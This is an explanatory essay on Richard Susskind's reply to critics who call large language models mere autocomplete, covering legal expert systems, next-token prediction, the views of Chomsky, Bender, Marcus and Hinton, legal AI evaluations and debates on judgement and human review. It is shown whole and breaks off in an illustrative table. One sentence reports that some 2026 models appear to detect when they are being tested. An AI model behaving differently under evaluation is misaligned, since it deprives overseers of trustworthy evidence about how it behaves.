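# Richard Susskind's reply to the claim that large language models are mere statistics

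## What critics mean by "just autocomplete", and who Susskind is

Richard Susskind is a British writer on law and technology who has worked on artificial intelligence since the early 1980s. Since 2023 he has been answering a common dismissal of generative AI, which covers systems that produce text, images, code or other content. Critics say that a chatbot such as ChatGPT is a statistical machine for guessing the next word, a bigger version of the autocomplete on a phone, and so cannot do work that calls for thought. Susskind replies that people should judge a system by its results, not by how it works inside, and that they can infer little about later systems from the faults of today's.

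### From two million paths to ChatGPT

Susskind took a law degree at Glasgow and then, from 1983 to 1986, wrote an Oxford doctorate on AI and law. With the lawyer Phillip Capper, he built a program to work out how long a claimant had to start proceedings over latent damage, which stays hidden for a time. Butterworths published it in 1988 as *Latent Damage Law*, a £64.50 hardback with two floppy disks. The program was a decision tree with over two million paths, and Susskind believes it was the first commercial AI system for lawyers. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, surprised him. In *Systems vs. Mindsets*, an American Arbitration Association podcast interview, he says he and his colleagues had not imagined anything so powerful or flexible in the 1980s and 1990s. In 2023 he called it the most remarkable development he had seen in over 40 years of AI, though "sometimes defective",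 in notes that Aldridge reprinted in *Generative AI won't disrupt law until late 2020s and beyond, says Susskind*. His fullest treatment of the subject for general readers is *How to Think About AI* (Oxford University Press, 2025).

The 1988 program was an expert system. In a paper that grew out of a 1990 report to the Council of Europe, Susskind described expert systems as applications that contain knowledge and apply it much as a human expert does. People put the knowledge in by hand. For ordinary contract claims in England, a programmer might write a rule that if the claim is for breach of contract, the claimant has six years from the breach, or twelve if the contract is a deed. The user answers a question, and the program follows the matching branch to the next one. Twenty-one yes-or-no questions in a row give 2²¹ paths, or 2,097,152, though a real tree is less regular.

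A lawyer can trace every answer from such a system back to a rule that somebody wrote. But the system cannot answer questions that no written rule covers, and law is full of exceptions and of words like "reasonable" that are hard to reduce to a yes or a no. Many legal expert systems of the 1980s never reached the public. *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System*, a personal retrospective by a researcher who began work in that decade, lists Susskind and Capper's system among those that did, but still treats the whole movement as a failure.

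Machine learning does not use hand-written rules. Developers supply examples and a measure of error, and the computer adjusts a very large set of numbers to reduce the error. Nobody writes "six years" into the program. If the finished system gives the right limitation period, the adjustments have made that answer likely, and no one can point to a line of code that produced it.

### Predicting the next word

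A large language model is a neural network that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to be useful. Next-token prediction means assigning a probability to every possible next piece of text (a token), choosing one, and repeating until the answer is complete. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains that tokens may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation.

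A model completing the sentence "In England, a claimant must normally sue for breach of contract within six ___" might score four of the possible next words as follows. The figures are invented.

| Candidate | Invented probability |
|---|---|
| years | 0.90 |
| months | 0.06 |
| weeks | 0.01 |
| days | 0.01 |

The remaining 0.02 is spread over all the other tokens. The program may pick the most probable token, "years", or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. If it draws at random, it will pick "months" about six times in a hundred, producing a fluent sentence that misstates the law. Either way, the program adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process for the next one.

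Training produces the numbers. When the next word in a real sentence is "years", the training procedure calculates a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to that word. The penalty is about 4.6 if the network gave "years" a probability of 0.01, and about 0.1 if it gave 0.90. The procedure then adjusts the network's numbers slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text.

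The critics start from the fact that the model never looks up the Limitation Act. But the scores it gives possible next words have to change with the sentence. If the sentence concerns a dependant's claim against a dead person's estate, the right word after "six" is "months" rather than "years". A model that makes this switch reliably, across many different wordings, has stored something that follows the law, whatever one calls it.

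"It predicts internet text" is a fair summary of the first stage of training, but it leaves out much about a 2026 model. *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, published by OpenAI, lists public data alongside data from partners, work by human trainers and researchers, information from users, and synthetic data, meaning text that computers generate for the purpose. More importantly, later training has a different aim. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers and developers use the ratings to adjust the network again. Developers also reward models for reaching answers that a program can check, especially in mathematics and coding. If raters marked down wrong law, the probability of "months" in the contract example would fall towards zero, even if half the internet had the period wrong. The model still produces one token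 after another, but its probabilities no longer estimate which token would come next on a typical web page.

The second International AI Safety Report, quoted in *AI Safety* (2026), found that improvements increasingly come from techniques developers apply after initial training, including ones that let a model use more computing power. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the report's scientists also found that systems which excel in complex settings still fail at simple tasks such as counting objects.

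### The critics' case

The best-known statement of the "just autocomplete" dismissal is *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, published in the New York Times on 8 March 2023 by two linguists, Noam Chomsky and Ian Roberts, and Jeffrey Watumull, who directs AI at a technology company. The essay describes ChatGPT as "a lumbering statistical engine for pattern matching" and contrasts it with a child, who works out the grammar of a language from very little speech. On Chomsky's theory, children can do this because an inborn universal grammar rules out most logically possible languages. ChatGPT needs hundreds of terabytes of data and, according to the essay, would learn a humanly impossible language as easily as English.

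On this basis, Chomsky and colleagues distinguish prediction from explanation. Anyone holding an apple can predict that it will fall when they let go. To explain the fall, they must add that it would not have happened without gravity. Chomsky and colleagues argue that machine learning does not take this second step, because a system that can learn that the earth is flat as easily as that it is round cannot distinguish the possible from the impossible. They expect this to cause mistakes. For example, a program may well take "John is too stubborn to talk to" to mean that John will not talk to anybody, by analogy with "John ate", which means that John ate something or other. They derive this error from their theory and report no test of it, although a test would take less than a minute.

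In their last example, a moral one, Watumull asked ChatGPT whether it would be right to make Mars habitable. It surveyed other people's opinions and gave none of its own, which Chomsky and his colleagues attribute to "a kind of super-autocomplete". They accept that such programs help with coding and with rhymes for light verse. They also accept that machines may one day match minds, but say this "cannot" happen while programs like ChatGPT dominate the field.

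Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, pays more attention to the person reading the output. In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues coined the phrase "stochastic parrot" for a system that strings words together according to how likely they are to occur together, without reference to meaning. Bender's encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026) places modern chatbots in a line with ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966. ELIZA turned "You hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you?" by swapping pronouns and adding a stock phrase. Weizenbaum's secretary nonetheless asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Bender argues that people always interpret words by asking what the author must have been trying to convey. This means imagining a mind behind the text, and people do it by reflex even when no mind is there. Large language models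 are far more complex than ELIZA and learn from data rather than following rules as ELIZA did. But Bender maintains that they too only manipulate linguistic form, so their fluency, which she calls a parlor trick, is no evidence of thought.

Bender's objection to test scores is harder to answer. Companies infer an ability such as reasoning from performance on a finite set of questions. Bender argues that without a theory of how the system gets its answers, the testers may be mistaking a model of how words are distributed for reasoning. Anyone who argues from results therefore has to explain what the results are evidence of. The objection has less force when the user only wants the result, since a correct limitation date is correct however the machine arrived at it. But somebody still has to know that the next date will be correct too.

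GZERO Media's *Is ChatGPT all it's cracked up to be?* quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who calls these tools "autocomplete on steroids". In *ChatGPT at age two*, Marcus objects that the systems try to maximise the probability of what other people have said, so their output is sometimes true and sometimes not, and they have no conception of the difference. In a passage that Jerz (2023) reposted, he complained that he had spent 22 years griping about hallucinations, the fluent false statements that models produce, while others kept promising a cure. By the time Hoffmann interviewed him for *'Not on the Best Path'*, he was arguing that large language models had reached a "point of diminishing returns".

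According to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), Marcus thinks large language models are useful but unlikely ever to deliver the revolution their developers promised, though he thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI) could. Susskind uses "AGI" to mean systems that appear to be as capable as humans at all tasks that need our full range of cognitive skills.

Lawyers have since taken up the phrase. Early in 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, predicted that AI would fully automate most of the tasks of lawyers and other office workers within 12 to 18 months. *'Autocomplete on steroids'* (Robbie, 2026) collects replies from Australia. The title comes from Ryan Solomons, a disputes partner at the firm RedeMont, who said that the models do not think and that legal problems need thought, empathy and an ethical approach. Two other objections do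 not depend on the autocomplete description. James Glissan, a solicitor, said that courts require accountability from a person, which would be just as true if a machine reasoned exactly like a barrister. Georgia Potgieter, an AI governance specialist at an insurer, said that legal data is messy.

### Three claims in one phrase

"It's just autocomplete" conflates three claims: the system only predicts text, so it cannot really do the work, so it never will. Each inference needs a further premise, and the critics supply different ones. To get from how the system works to what it can do, Chomsky and colleagues must assume that the work requires explanation and that prediction can never amount to explanation. Marcus must assume that reliable answers require a separate grasp of truth, and Solomons must assume that legal problems cannot be solved without thought and empathy. Bender's argument is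 more cautious, since it mostly attacks other people's grounds for believing that the system has the ability.

Inferring what future AI will be unable to do from what current systems cannot do requires two further assumptions. The fault must come from the mechanism itself, as Chomsky and colleagues imply when they call the defects "ineradicable", and later systems must keep that mechanism. Both Chomsky and Marcus leave room for a different kind of machine, so even if they are right about large language models, it does not follow that AI will never do the work.

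One could also contest the claim about mechanism, or at least the word "only" in it. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks, contests it in a lecture that Farouk discusses in *My Favourite Photo of Noam Chomsky and Where He Stands*. His evidence is a tiny model from 1985 that represented each word by six numerical features. The model came to encode nationality and generation as it learned to predict, though nobody had programmed them in. Hinton concludes that large models, with millions of such features, really do understand what they produce.

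Susskind's argument does not depend on Hinton being right. He largely grants the claim about mechanism, and told the American Arbitration Association that it was "entirely right" to say machines cannot judge in the way humans do. He attributes their performance to huge amounts of data, remarkable algorithms and processing power. In Rose's report *Susskind* (2026), he treats the data as an advantage, contrasting the "oceans" of it that machines trained on with the "modest mini-databases of personal experience" that humans rely on. But he disputes that anything follows from the mechanism about the machines' ability or their future, and he accuses critics of judging a technology's long-term potential by its current version.

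He also suspects a motive. Cross, reviewing *How to Think About AI* for the Law Gazette, observes that lawyers can use a little knowledge of the "glorified text-prediction engine" kind to support what Susskind calls not-us thinking, the belief that AI will change every profession except one's own. That may well describe some of the lawyers who repeat the phrase, but it does not answer Chomsky, whom Susskind treats as a serious opponent who focuses on the wrong thing. According to the Publishers Weekly review, the book uses Chomsky as its example of a process-thinker and Henry Kissinger as its example of an outcome-thinker.

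## Judging a system by its results and not by how it works

Susskind builds the third chapter of *How to Think About AI* on the contrast between Chomsky and Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, who he thinks were judging different things. Twelve days before Chomsky's essay on ChatGPT came out, Kissinger published "ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution" in the Wall Street Journal with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. Chomsky asked whether ChatGPT handles language as a mind does. Susskind calls this process-thinking, which means judging a system by how it works inside. Kissinger was interested in what such systems would do to the world. Susskind calls it outcome-thinking when people judge a system, or a profession, by the results it delivers.

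In *Susskind, R.: How to Think About AI*, Mlčáková (2025) says that the distinction between how AI works and what it does unifies the second part of the book. Susskind also uses it to sort definitions of AI. Mlčáková complains that he pushes his own opinions too hard, and he is not neutral on this question. In a LinkedIn review, Paul Morrison places Susskind firmly among the outcome-thinkers, and compares complaining that AI does not think like a human to complaining that a submarine does not swim.

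Cross warns that process-thinking could lead lawmakers to regulate today's technology and miss whatever comes next. The historian of computing Janet Abbate worries instead about the neglect of process. Naughton (2026), in *Abbate on Susskind on AI*, quotes her objection that the book never urges readers to think about how people could design or deploy AI differently. Those are largely choices about process, and someone who looks only at a system's outputs may not notice that anyone made them.

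### Patients do not want neurosurgeons

Susskind had the idea well before ChatGPT. In *AI, work and ‘outcome-thinking’*, an essay for the British Academy, Susskind (2018) recalls telling two thousand neurosurgeons that what patients really want is health, not neurosurgeons. He granted that neurosurgeons were the best solution available for some problems, but guessed that in about 50 years people would find it remarkable that anyone used to cut heads open. He thought surgeons who pictured a future of robotic surgery were making the same mistake as those who pictured no change, because non-invasive treatment would eventually replace surgery altogether.

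The essay makes the same argument about other professions. Taxpayers want their financial information to reach the authorities in the right form, and 50 million Americans were already using online tools to file their returns. Litigants want someone to resolve their disputes fairly and conclusively. Susskind argues that if scientists developed an affordable vaccine against all cancers, nobody would restrict it to protect oncologists' livelihoods.

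His legal example is the court advocate. In 2018 he agreed with lawyers who said that a robot could not stand up and argue before a judge, and put the prospect "light years" away. But in an online court the parties submit their evidence and arguments electronically, and a human judge sends back a binding decision the same way, so neither a person nor a machine has to make a speech.

Susskind used this example to attack what he calls task-based thinking. Professionals break their job into tasks, work out which ones a machine might do, and feel safe if enough are left. He complained that most reports on the future of work did the same, often relying on labour economists' distinction between routine and non-routine work, which he considered outdated. The method fails when a task is impossible to automate but also unnecessary.

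Susskind's argument is a good point about forecasting jobs, but it is a weaker answer to people who call ChatGPT autocomplete. The online court changes the process so that no one has to make a speech, and the cancer vaccine prevents the disease an oncologist would treat. The critics are usually talking about a task that remains, such as finding the right limitation period, and they doubt that a machine can do it by predicting text. The tax example is more relevant, since the software produces the same return that an accountant would. But conventional tax software follows rules that people wrote, much like Susskind's own 1988 program. The example shows that a machine can reach a professional result without thinking, but not whether next-token prediction is a good way to reach one.

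### The argument step by step

Applied to large language models, Susskind's reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. People who use a professional service want the result, and not the way in which the professional produces it.
2. Quite unlike means can produce the same result.
3. So a machine may be able to deliver the result without working as a human professional does.
4. A large language model works statistically, which is not how a human professional works.
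5. So the fact that it works statistically does not show that it cannot deliver the result.
6. If it does deliver the result reliably, and is cheaper, better, quicker or more convenient, users will switch to it.

Step 5 does not depend on step 1. A statistical machine could write a perfect contract even if every client preferred to deal with a human. Clients' preferences matter only at step 6, where Susskind makes a conditional prediction about what they will do. In the 2018 essay, he expects the market to switch when new methods can deliver outcomes "reliably" and are "demonstrably" better in some respect. The argument mainly removes a bad reason for saying that no system could be good enough, and we still need evidence to judge any particular system.

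Susskind calls that bad reason the AI fallacy, the mistaken belief that machines can do clever things only by copying how people do them. It contradicts step 2. In a talk that Rose reported, Susskind said lawyers commit the fallacy "all the time". They say that they are safe because their work requires them to think and be creative, and a machine can do neither. This follows only if thinking and creativity are the only way to get the result, and Susskind says machines "don't use the same toolkit as us".

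Not every argument based on how a system works commits this fallacy. Someone who knows that a sundial needs sunlight can conclude that it is useless at night without assuming that only a pendulum clock can tell the time. Chomsky's argument that prediction cannot supply explanation has the same form. He may be wrong about what the work requires or about what the models have learned, but he does not need to assume that a machine must copy a human.

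### Hinton's objection to the word "just"

Geoffrey Hinton answers the claim differently. He accepts that the models predict the next word but denies that this is a modest achievement. In *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, a podcast interview with Mounk, he describes a crude program that keeps a big table of phrases. Because "fish and chips" has occurred many times in its text, the program predicts "chips" after "fish and". Hinton thinks that people who talk about stochastic parrots have this program in mind. But when the text so far is a question and the next word begins the answer, he argues, a system cannot predict that word really well unless it understands the question, so training a model to predict forces it to understand.

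Hinton also uses the models to argue against Chomsky's theory of language. They start with no innate knowledge of grammar and learn it extremely well from a great deal of text, which he takes as proof that learning a language does not require such innate knowledge. This is a fair answer to the claim that a general learning method could never pick up grammar. It does not settle how children learn it, since they hear far less language than the models are trained on.

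The statistician Andrew Gelman disagrees with Hinton that good prediction requires understanding. In *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding “glorified autocomplete”* (2023), he describes his own behaviour in research meetings. When somebody explains a problem that reminds him of an old one, he says so. The reply is often useful, but Gelman regards it as shallow and associative, unlike the effort of reasoning something through. If people can converse this way, good completion does not prove understanding. A reader commenting on the post added that Hinton merely asserts that understanding is "the only way" to predict well. The reader argued that one could just as easily assume ChatGPT does not understand and conclude that good prediction does not require understanding.

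Hinton's argument is strongest for a model that predicts as well as possible. Actual models fall somewhere between the phrase table and that ideal, and his argument gives no way to tell where.

Susskind's argument does not depend on Hinton's claim that large language models understand. But that claim gives Hinton a reason to expect good answers to new questions, since a system that understands contract law ought to handle a contract unlike any it has processed. Susskind sets aside how the systems work, so he needs another reason to expect good answers.

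### What the mechanism says about the next case

The main difficulty with judging a system purely by its results is that the results so far are finite, and the next user's question is probably not among them. A sundial tested only at noon on sunny days would get a perfect score, and only someone who knows how it works could predict that it will fail at midnight. Bender makes much the same objection to test scores, complaining that testers have no theory of how the system gets its answers.

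Knowing how a large language model works helps predict where it may fail. Because the model learned from text, it will probably do worse on subjects that people have written little about. It is also likely to struggle with rare cases that resemble common ones, such as the dependant's claim with a six-month time limit among many contract claims with a six-year limit.

For *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), an annotator checked every law and precedent that language models, including OpenAI's o3, cited in their exam essays. The models had invented or misstated 66.9% of the precedents but only 14.8% of the laws. Of all the subjects, criminal procedure had the fewest citations (278) and the highest error rate (41.4%). Books and websites repeat the text of a statute far more often than the details of most individual cases, so this is roughly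 the pattern one would expect from the text-prediction account. The results are some evidence for that account but not proof, because outsiders cannot see how often each source occurred in the training data.

A model that does well on questions drafted by lawyers may also do worse on questions from ordinary users. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) points out that people without lawyers often describe their problem in everyday language, or in terms of a popular misconception about the law. The paper presents the drop in performance as plausible but does not measure it.

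Some 2026 models show signs of detecting when they are being tested, so tests may be a poorer guide to how they behave elsewhere.

A statistical mechanism makes some failures more likely than others, but that does not show that the machine cannot do the work. Predictions based on the mechanism also need checking, as Chomsky's untested example about stubborn John shows. Even so, an outcome-thinker should take an interest in process, if only to decide what to test.

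### Testing legal AI like a medicine

Susskind called for more testing at a conference in the month he stepped down, after 25 years, as technology adviser to England's most senior judge. According to Legal Futures' *Susskind ends time as LCJ’s tech adviser as he predicts AI future*, he referred to the trials that new medicines go through before release and complained that law had no "systematic method" for comparing AI systems. The comparison with medicine supports his view that a system should be judged by its results, since doctors prescribed aspirin for some 70 years before anyone worked out how it acts on the body. But drug regulators also consider how a drug works when they decide which side effects to look for and which patients might react differently from the people in the trial.

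Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) is the sort of comparison he asked for. Law firms including Reed Smith and Paul Weiss contributed to a set of 200 research questions on US law, with reference answers. In July 2025 Vals AI put the questions to ChatGPT and to three specialist legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Lawyers from a US firm answered the same questions using any research tool they liked except generative AI. At least two other lawyers or law librarians then marked each anonymised answer. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and clarity and presentation 10%.

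The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, counting only the questions each product answered, ChatGPT scored 80% and the specialist products scored between 78% and 81%. The average AI score was higher than the lawyers' score on 150 of the questions. The lawyers scored higher on four of the ten question types, and Vals AI thinks they had an advantage where a question required context or judgement.

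The comparison has some weaknesses, most of which Vals AI acknowledges. The lawyers may have lost marks for missing elements of the reference answer because they wrote shorter answers, though they received fewer zeros than the products did. Each question specified which jurisdiction the products should search, and nobody could ask a follow-up. Vendors could withdraw their product before publication, and at least one participating vendor is a customer of Vals AI or has a similar commercial tie to it.

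Even so, these numbers are hard to reconcile with the belief that next-token prediction rules out useful legal research. The products also date from mid-2025, which is a long time ago in this field. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) summarises another favourable result, a blind study by Salinas and colleagues in which sixteen US law professors rated short answers to legal questions and preferred the models' answers to those of human peers.

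The Vals AI results also give a small test of the worry about unusual cases. Fourteen questions involved the law of more than one jurisdiction, and scores on these were 14 points lower on average. Only ChatGPT showed no drop. This sample is too small to settle much, but all the products relied on language models, so the difference suggests that the mechanism alone is a rough guide to performance.

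A lawyer still cannot tell from an average score whether to trust a particular document. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, distinguishes how often a legal AI tool fails, how serious the failures are, and how likely someone is to notice them in time. Existing studies measure how often particular tools fail, but hardly measure the other two. Omissions are especially hard to notice because nothing on the page points to them. A lawyer can look up a suspicious citation, but has to redo the research to find a controlling case that the tool missed.

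Williams reviewed the rules and guidance on AI for New York's courts. They repeatedly call for evidence that does not exist, such as error rates, so they prescribe training, checklists and careful human review instead. Where a judge adopts the state's 2026 model rule, even people without a lawyer must understand the "capabilities and limitations" of the tools they use. The missing evidence supports Susskind's complaint about the lack of testing. It also means that, for most legal tasks, nobody can yet show that a system works "reliably", as his own condition requires.

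### The limits Susskind conceded

In the 2018 essay, Susskind admits three limits to outcome-thinking and calls them "peripheral" to his main point. At least two of them look more serious than that for legal AI.

Susskind accepts in principle that some ways of working may be valuable in themselves, but he says he struggles to find examples and leaves it to traditionalists to argue the case. Some lawyers would cite the courtroom, but he does not accept that as a general rule. His own wording makes his position harder to defend than he admits. He says litigants want their disputes resolved *fairly*, and many of them would count a proper hearing as part of what makes a decision fair. If so, part of the process belongs to the result, and step 1 cannot cleanly separate the two.

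New methods must also be sustainable. Susskind sees little point in scrapping an old system if its replacement cannot last, and says society might have to keep some of the old people and processes to support the new one. Language models depend on the old system in this way. They learn law from judgments and commentary that people wrote, and in a common-law country new law comes partly from cases that people argue before judges. Testing the models also depends on the profession. Practising lawyers supplied the reference answers for the Vals AI study, and lawyers and law librarians did the marking. If firms stop training juniors to do legal research, it is unclear who will write the reference answers in 20 years.

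Finally, what clients want may not be what they need. Susskind says that inexpert consumers may not know what is best for them, and that even expert ones are held back by what they think is possible. He is mostly thinking of people who fail to imagine something better, and quotes Steve Jobs to that effect. With legal AI, though, a client may also be happy with a bad answer. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* says the most worrying outcome, and probably the most likely, is that the user starts from a mistaken idea of the law and the model accepts it and builds on it. A tenant who wrongly believes that a landlord's broken promise cancels the rent could get a clear, confident letter saying so within seconds, and be satisfied with the service until the landlord went to court.

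## Whether judgement, reasons and trust can be replaced by results

A good solicitor would have warned the tenant not to rely on the landlord's broken promise. Many lawyers would say that this takes judgement, which a statistical machine cannot have. Susskind says they regard this as the "killer objection", and he answers it in the 30th-anniversary edition of his book *The Future of Law*. As Rose reported in September 2026, the answer runs roughly like this:

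1. Judgement is a human process, a tool that people use on certain kinds of problem.
2. People use it to manage uncertainty.
3. So the thing to ask about a machine is whether it can handle uncertainty, and not whether it can exercise judgement.
4. Machines can handle uncertainty, "manifestly and absolutely", because of the data they trained on.
5. So the judgement objection "falls away".

Susskind had made the argument some years earlier, at an event that the British Academy wrote up. When a Professor Mayer asked whether people could rely on an algorithm to exercise judgement and discretion, Susskind asked what problem judgement solves. He said people use it when they lack the knowledge, expertise or experience to find the best answer. He gave two examples of machines at work. Lex Machina supposedly predicts the results of American patent disputes more accurately than patent lawyers do, and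 a Hong Kong venture capital fund had appointed an algorithm to its board in 2014, with a vote on investments. In both examples, events eventually show whether the machine was right.

Step 4 is less obvious than Susskind suggests, because handling uncertainty requires both giving good answers when information is incomplete and knowing how far to trust them. A large amount of data plainly helps with the first. The second is a separate skill. For example, if a system gives each of 100 claims a 70% chance of success, about 70 of them should succeed. A lawyer with good judgement also knows when to stop and ask a specialist. A system can be trained on far more cases than any lawyer has read and still be bad at judging how reliable its answers are.

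### Can submarines swim?

Susskind compares asking whether AI can make judgements to asking whether a submarine swims or an aeroplane flaps its wings. The submarine comes from a conference talk that the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra gave in Austin, Texas, in November 1984. In that talk, *The threats to computing science*, Dijkstra (1984) complained that Alan Turing had helped to confuse the young field by looking for criteria to settle whether machines can think. Dijkstra considered that question "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim".

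Dijkstra was no enthusiast for automation, though. In the same talk he attacked the "dogma" that machines can do whatever we can do, only better and cheaper. That June he had tried to order a telephone for September, and the woman taking the order told him that he would drop out of the computer after 30 days. One can agree with him that whether machines can think is irrelevant and still believe, as he did, that computers often make a service worse.

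The comparison works for submarines because their purpose is to carry people and weapons under water, and it doesn't matter whether we call that swimming. In an Olympic race, the swimming itself is the point, so a submarine couldn't take a swimmer's place. Predicting the outcome of a patent dispute is like crossing the Channel, in that only the result matters. Some of the other things that lawyers and judges do may be more like the race.

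### Choosing between values

Lucy (2023), in *Algorithms and adjudication*, describes cases in which the parties agree on the facts but the law is in doubt, and more information would not settle the matter. In *Riggs v Palmer*, which a New York court decided in 1889, an heir had murdered the man whose will named him. The law required courts to give effect to a valid will, but it also barred anyone from benefiting from their own wrong. Following the legal philosophers Neil MacCormick and Ronald Dworkin, Lucy argues that judges in such cases weigh considerations like justice, common sense and convenience, which cannot all be measured on one scale. Two conscientious judges can know everything about the case and still disagree. Lucy calls the choice a judge makes in such a case judgement, and it does not fit Susskind's step 2, since the judges are not short of knowledge.

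Past decisions are a limited guide to such choices. In 1951 the Court of Appeal held that, without a contract, a person who made a careless statement owed no duty of care to someone who lost money by relying on it. English lawyers thought the point was settled for about a decade, until the House of Lords decided in 1963 that such a duty could exist. A machine trained on the judgments of the 1950s would probably have predicted that the House of Lords would find no duty.

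Predicting a decision, even accurately, differs from making one. Lucy discusses a 2016 study whose program predicted the outcomes of 584 cases at the European Court of Human Rights with 79% accuracy on average. The court had already decided all of them, and the program worked from the court's published account of the facts. "Accuracy" here means agreement with the judges. If a machine replaced the judges, there would be no judges' decisions to compare its decisions with, and somebody would have to say what counts as a good decision.

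This does not show that a machine cannot decide a hard case. A chatbot can write a decision that prefers one principle to another, and it may argue the point well. Lucy's main targets expect AI to make the law so certain that courts have little left to do. Susskind is not one of them, and Lucy's footnote lists him as a "moderate" instance. Still, step 5 claims too much, because when a machine chooses between values, its training has settled how much weight each one gets, and a litigant may reasonably ask who approved that weighting.

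Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, thinks that judging also requires feeling. In a newspaper article, which Scottish Legal News summarised in June 2026 (*Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*), he wrote that a judge's moral and emotional response matters and that AI cannot empathise with people's "failings and their follies". Susskind thinks even family law could be run "differently, but sensitively", with systems that detect human emotions and express something like them. Sumption also predicts that people will accept a decision against them less readily from a machine. This is a claim about results that a trial could test, but for now there are only anecdotes. One comes from Bridget McCormack, who is not a neutral source because she heads the American Arbitration Association, which is building an AI-based dispute service. She says lawyers tell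 her that nobody will want the service, while business owners ask how soon it will be ready.

### When the stated reasons may not be the real ones

Another objection is that a court owes people reasons, and nobody can follow a large neural network's working well enough to say why it reached its answer. Susskind replied on the American Arbitration Association's podcast in 2025 that judges are not transparent either. He said they do not know what went on in their brains, so he thinks it safer to call the reasons they give "ostensible". He concludes that we should not expect more of machines than we already get from humans. McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, agreed. She had reviewed the decisions of about a thousand judicial officers over ten years, and said she could not explain some of their conclusions.

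The better reply to Susskind is that published reasons are useful even when they are not what moved the judge. According to Lucy, judges who write about their work mostly reject the idea that their published reasons hide the real ones, but this is a weak reply because Susskind says that judges cannot know.

Suppose a court refuses bail to a man charged with burglary. If the judge says he has no fixed address and may not turn up for trial, his lawyer can come back with a letter from a sister who has a spare room. If the judge is instead worried that he may threaten a witness, the spare room doesn't address that, and the lawyer should propose that he live in another town. The lawyer can't know which to offer if the court gives only a refusal or a risk score of 0.71. The court also owes the man an explanation because it is holding him in a cell when nobody has convicted him of anything.

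Suppose the judge actually detained the man for his insolent manner. The stated reason still gives the man some protection. Once he has an address, the judge must either release him or put a different reason on the record, where a higher court can read it. If the judge keeps inventing reasons, the record will start to look suspicious.

Susskind could accept all this and add reasons to the results a system must deliver. Chatbots already write them fluently. A machine would also have an advantage over the judge, because a court could rerun the same application with a different name or address and see whether the answer changed. But written reasons protect the man only if they constrain the next decision. If the system can refuse him again with a new justification each time, he is no better off than he was with the score. Someone must also be able to overrule the system, and someone must be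 accountable for its errors.

### The trusted adviser and the lawyer's duty

Outside court, the equivalent objection is that clients want an adviser they can trust. Susskind anticipated it in 2018, when Rose reported him as saying that people who insist on an empathetic human counsellor "confuse means with ends".

John Flood, an English legal academic working in Australia, replied the same year in a blog post, *Are professions merely a set of outcomes?* He says that trusted advisers in a way do not deliver outcomes at all, but offer interpretations, make connections and suggest unexpected ideas. He also argues that professions give their members a culture and a satisfying career, which they lose when their work is judged only by its results.

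The part about careers may well be true, but it concerns lawyers' interests, and Susskind openly puts clients' interests first. The part about advice was already weak in 2018. A reader commented that a trusted adviser helps the client to make better decisions, which is a form of problem-solving, and Flood called the comment "spot on". The part about advice looks weaker now that chatbots produce interpretations and unexpected connections in large amounts. But a chatbot does not obviously provide someone who has to be on the client's side and who will suffer if they are not.

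*AI can do the work but it cannot inherit the lawyer's duty* (2026), a guest post on Legal Futures by the futurologist Rocky Scopelliti, starts with a foreign lawyer whom the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal struck off for using misleading AI-generated quotations and citations in his own defence. Scopelliti expects the harder problem to come when AI is usually right. A lawyer who approves a long AI analysis remains responsible for it without having reasoned it through. He says that an AI system cannot meaningfully explain a judgement, reconsider it or face discipline for getting it wrong, as a lawyer can.

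A chatbot can produce an explanation and revise it when challenged. But it cannot lose its licence or its livelihood, so Scopelliti's argument holds however much the technology improves. The duty need not stay with an individual lawyer, though. Parliament could make the company that supplies the system liable for bad advice, and a regulator could ban the product. Rose reports that Susskind expects the legal businesses that thrive to be those that build AI systems, and they would be an obvious place to put the duty. Clients could then sue the business for bad advice, but they might not have a person to confide in.

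### Whether human supervision helps

The usual safeguard is a "human in the loop", a person who checks what the machine produces. Scopelliti doubts that this check is always meaningful. If the lawyer has to redo the analysis to verify it, much of the saving disappears, but if the lawyer doesn't redo it, it is unclear what counts as checking.

Lord Sales, the deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, worries about who will be able to check AI's work. Hilborne (2026), in *Sales*, reports a speech in which he said that lawyers develop judgement through the junior work that AI is taking over. They read 50 cases and slowly learn which ones matter, or draft a note and watch a senior colleague criticise it. He warned that a firm that cuts this work may gain productivity this year but fail to produce experts for the next ten years. He said that judges who stop researching and writing will lose their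 critical faculties too. He proposes training some lawyers without AI, so that a smaller "expert cadre" can supervise it.

Susskind expects most systems to need no human supervision by the early 2030s, and says that a human in the loop "will more likely diminish than improve performance". beck-aktuell's *Rezension "The Future of Law"* (2026), a German review of the anniversary edition, describes this as a future in which people make more mistakes than AI. Rose reports no evidence for the forecast, but the idea is not absurd. A reviewer corrects some wrong answers but also spoils some right ones, so as the machine improves, review can come to introduce more errors than it removes.

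Suppose a reviewer corrects 60% of the wrong answers and changes 2% of the right ones to wrong ones. These figures are invented, and the results are rounded.

| What the human reviews | Wrong before | Corrected | Spoiled | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 answers, 10% wrong | 100 | 60 | 18 | 58 |
| 1,000 answers, 1% wrong | 10 | 6 | 20 | 24 |
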